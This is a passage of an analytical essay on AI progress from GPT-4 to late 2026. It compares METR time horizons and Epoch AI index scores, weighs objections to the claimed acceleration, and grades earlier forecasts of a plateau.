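| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 18.7 | – |
| o1-preview (September 2024) | 22.2 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 29.6 | – |
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | 9.2 | about 5 |
| o1 (December 2024) | 39.2 | – |
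| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 138 | 214 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 289 | 320 |

The original results support the earlier conclusion about which models clearly passed GPT-4. The interval for the June version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet just overlaps GPT-4's, while the intervals for o1-preview and the October Sonnet are entirely above it. GPT-4o's horizon was less than twice GPT-4's after 20 months, so someone who used only OpenAI's chat models had some reason to think progress had plateaued.

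These data also show that Claude 3 Opus was about level with GPT-4 on METR's tasks, not behind it. Opus's horizon on the original test was 6.4 minutes, slightly longer than GPT-4's. The 3 minutes 57 seconds that Epoch AI lists for Opus probably comes from the revised test, on which GPT-4 scored 3.5 minutes.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimates that the longest time horizon of any model has doubled every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. The original test gave doubling times of 165 and 109 days, so progress since 2023 looks about 20% faster on the revised test. More than half of the tasks in the revised test were new or altered, and METR acknowledges that the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

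The longest horizons are the least certain. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that take a person eight hours or more. *How to game the METR plot* objects that the original estimates for leading models depended on just 14 tasks of the relevant length. In March 2026, METR corrected a statistical mistake, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, according to its *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). METR now considers any horizon above 16 hours unreliable. These problems matter little for the comparison with GPT-4, because even a 20% cut would leave GPT-5's horizon about 50 times as long as GPT-4's on the revised test.

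### Objections to the speed-up

Three of Epoch AI's four measures show acceleration, but all three draw heavily on mathematics and programming. Companies have concentrated on these fields, where a computer can check the answers. Epoch AI therefore warns that models may not have improved as much on tasks whose results are harder to check.

The fourth measure, based on WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML also involves programming, but it gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent training has not focused on such conditions. Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed an acceleration. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that progress sped up equally across all kinds of programming.

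METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied a similar method to nine existing benchmarks from a range of fields. It found broadly exponential growth in time horizons, but from very different starting points. In some fields, models could still do only tasks that take people seconds or minutes. METR has also found that models do much worse when people judge the whole result than when a program runs tests on it. The speed-up is therefore well established for technical work that a program can check, and much less so for work in general.

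Lewis's objection that the index has no equal units also applies to these rates. Epoch AI calls an index score "an abstract number". Stretching the upper part of the scale would make recent progress look faster without changing the order of the models. METR's minutes have a clearer meaning, but its trend depends on a similar assumption, that going from five minutes to ten is as large a step as going from five hours to ten.

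The speed-up may also be temporary. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning makes up a sizable share of companies' compute spending. A company that devotes 5% of its compute to reinforcement learning can increase that share tenfold only once. After that, the compute used for reinforcement learning can grow only about as fast as total compute.

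The index does not yet show such a slowdown. The best score rose by 12.5 points in the ten months from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5, or about 15 points per year. The September 2026 data run to mid-August, and no model in them had passed Fable 5. This left the best score two points below the trend, a gap equal to about seven weeks of progress and well within the range Epoch AI would expect from chance.

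### GPT-5 and the second round of plateau claims

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, and claims of a plateau returned. Many people had expected a leap like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 but found a modest improvement over the models they already had. Marcus called it overhyped and underwhelming.

The disappointment was understandable, because GPT-5 scored only 2.5 points above o3-pro, which OpenAI had released 58 days earlier. But that gain was close to the roughly 2.2 points expected over 58 days at a rate of 14 points per year. Nine other models had led the index since GPT-4, and each had already delivered part of the improvement that people expected from GPT-5.

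Measured from GPT-4, the advance was large. GPT-5 scored 23.8 points higher on the index, and Epoch AI calculated that its time horizon was 25 times as long. GPT-4's had been 36 times as long as GPT-3's, but OpenAI had taken five months longer to get there. The time per doubling was almost the same:

$$\frac{1{,}020 \text{ days}}{\log_2 36} \approx 197 \text{ days} \qquad \frac{877 \text{ days}}{\log_2 25} \approx 189 \text{ days}$$

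By this measure, the slow year after GPT-4 was a pause in a steady long-term trend. This calculation uses METR's original test, and the second step would be faster on the revised one. Epoch AI compared the two steps on ordinary benchmarks and found large gains in both, but it had deliberately chosen tests on which the older model struggled.

In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (October 2025), Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, contributors to the International AI Safety Report, made a broader case against a plateau. They pointed out that the best score on FrontierMath, a set of problems that take experts hours or days, had risen from about 10% to 25% that year. They noted that such gains had come largely without bigger training runs, and concluded that capabilities were more likely to keep improving than to level off.

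They were right about the following year. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, scored below 10% on FrontierMath's hardest tier, and Claude Fable 5 scored 88% in June 2026, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. This rules out a general ceiling near GPT-5's level, but other abilities may not have improved as much, because the new training methods work best in mathematics.

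### How the forecasts of 2023 and 2024 turned out

| Forecaster | Forecast | Later result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman | OpenAI will improve its models by means other than size | Reasoning training brought larger gains than GPT-4.5's extra scale | Mostly right |
| Gates | GPT-5 will not be much better than GPT-4 | GPT-5 scored 23.8 points higher | Wrong |
| Aschenbrenner | The year after GPT-4 will be the slowest for some time | The best score rose by 0.3 points that year and by about 16 in each of the next two | Right |
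| Marcus | 2024 will bring seven to ten GPT-4-level models and no massive advance | Many companies matched GPT-4, but o1 scored 16.5 points above it | Half right |
| Mollick | Models that clearly surpass GPT-4 are expected within months | OpenAI released o1-preview five months later | Right |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Training compute will probably keep growing for now | Grok 3 and GPT-4.5 used 17 to 18 times GPT-4's compute | Right |
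| Lee | Companies will continue to be disappointed by scaling up Transformers | GPT-4.5 fell short of hopes, but reasoning models advanced quickly | Undecided |

Gates's standard for a major improvement was the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4, over which METR's estimates imply that the time horizon grew more than a hundredfold. GPT-5 did not match that standard, but the earlier jump covered two generations of models and his forecast concerned only one.

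Marcus's record is more mixed than the table shows. If GPT-4's 13-point lead over GPT-3.5 Turbo made it a massive advance, then o1 was one too. He did better with his tentative forecast that 2025 might bring no model widely accepted as a huge leap in every area, which fits GPT-5's reception. He also expected uneven improvement, and progress was concentrated in mathematics and programming, but he underestimated how far models could advance in this way.

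GPT-5 arrived 29 months after GPT-4, which also vindicated Sevilla's advice to judge the delay by the 33 months between GPT-3 and GPT-4.

### Whether the leading companies are close together again

In the September 2026 data, the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI are 0.8 points apart, or about three weeks of progress at the recent rate of 14 points per year. The best models from Moonshot, Google, Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Meta are between 5.2 and 7.3 points behind Anthropic's. The overall spread of 7.3 points is wider than in mid-2024, when flagship models from five companies scored within 3.5 points of one another, but it represents about the same amount of time. A gap of 7.3 points takes about six months to close at the recent rate, and 3.5 points took about seven months at the earlier rate of 6 points per year.

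The order at the top kept changing in the autumn. In September, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tied for first place at 53 points on a separate index from Artificial Analysis. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 took first place from Google's Gemini 4 Carbon with a score of 65, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. The same month, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra second. The firm was replacing some of its tests, so the difference between 53 and 65 does not measure two months of progress.

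Different companies also led on different tests in November, as scores in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* show:

| Test | Anthropic | OpenAI (GPT-6 Astra) | Google (Gemini 4 Carbon) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierSWE v2 (programming) | 69.9% (Fable 5.2) | 65.5% | 61.2% |
| AutomationBench (business workflows) | 51.4% (Fable 5.2) | 41.4% | 53.9% |
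| Terminal-Bench-Science (scientific research) | 74.6% (Mythos 5.2) | 68.1% | 64.8% |

The leading companies' models are therefore close together again, but their level has kept rising, whereas the best score in early 2024 was almost the same as a year before. Models that are close overall can still differ widely in particular skills. On RoboDojo, which tests control of a simulated two-armed robot, Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% and GPT-6 Astra 29.8%.
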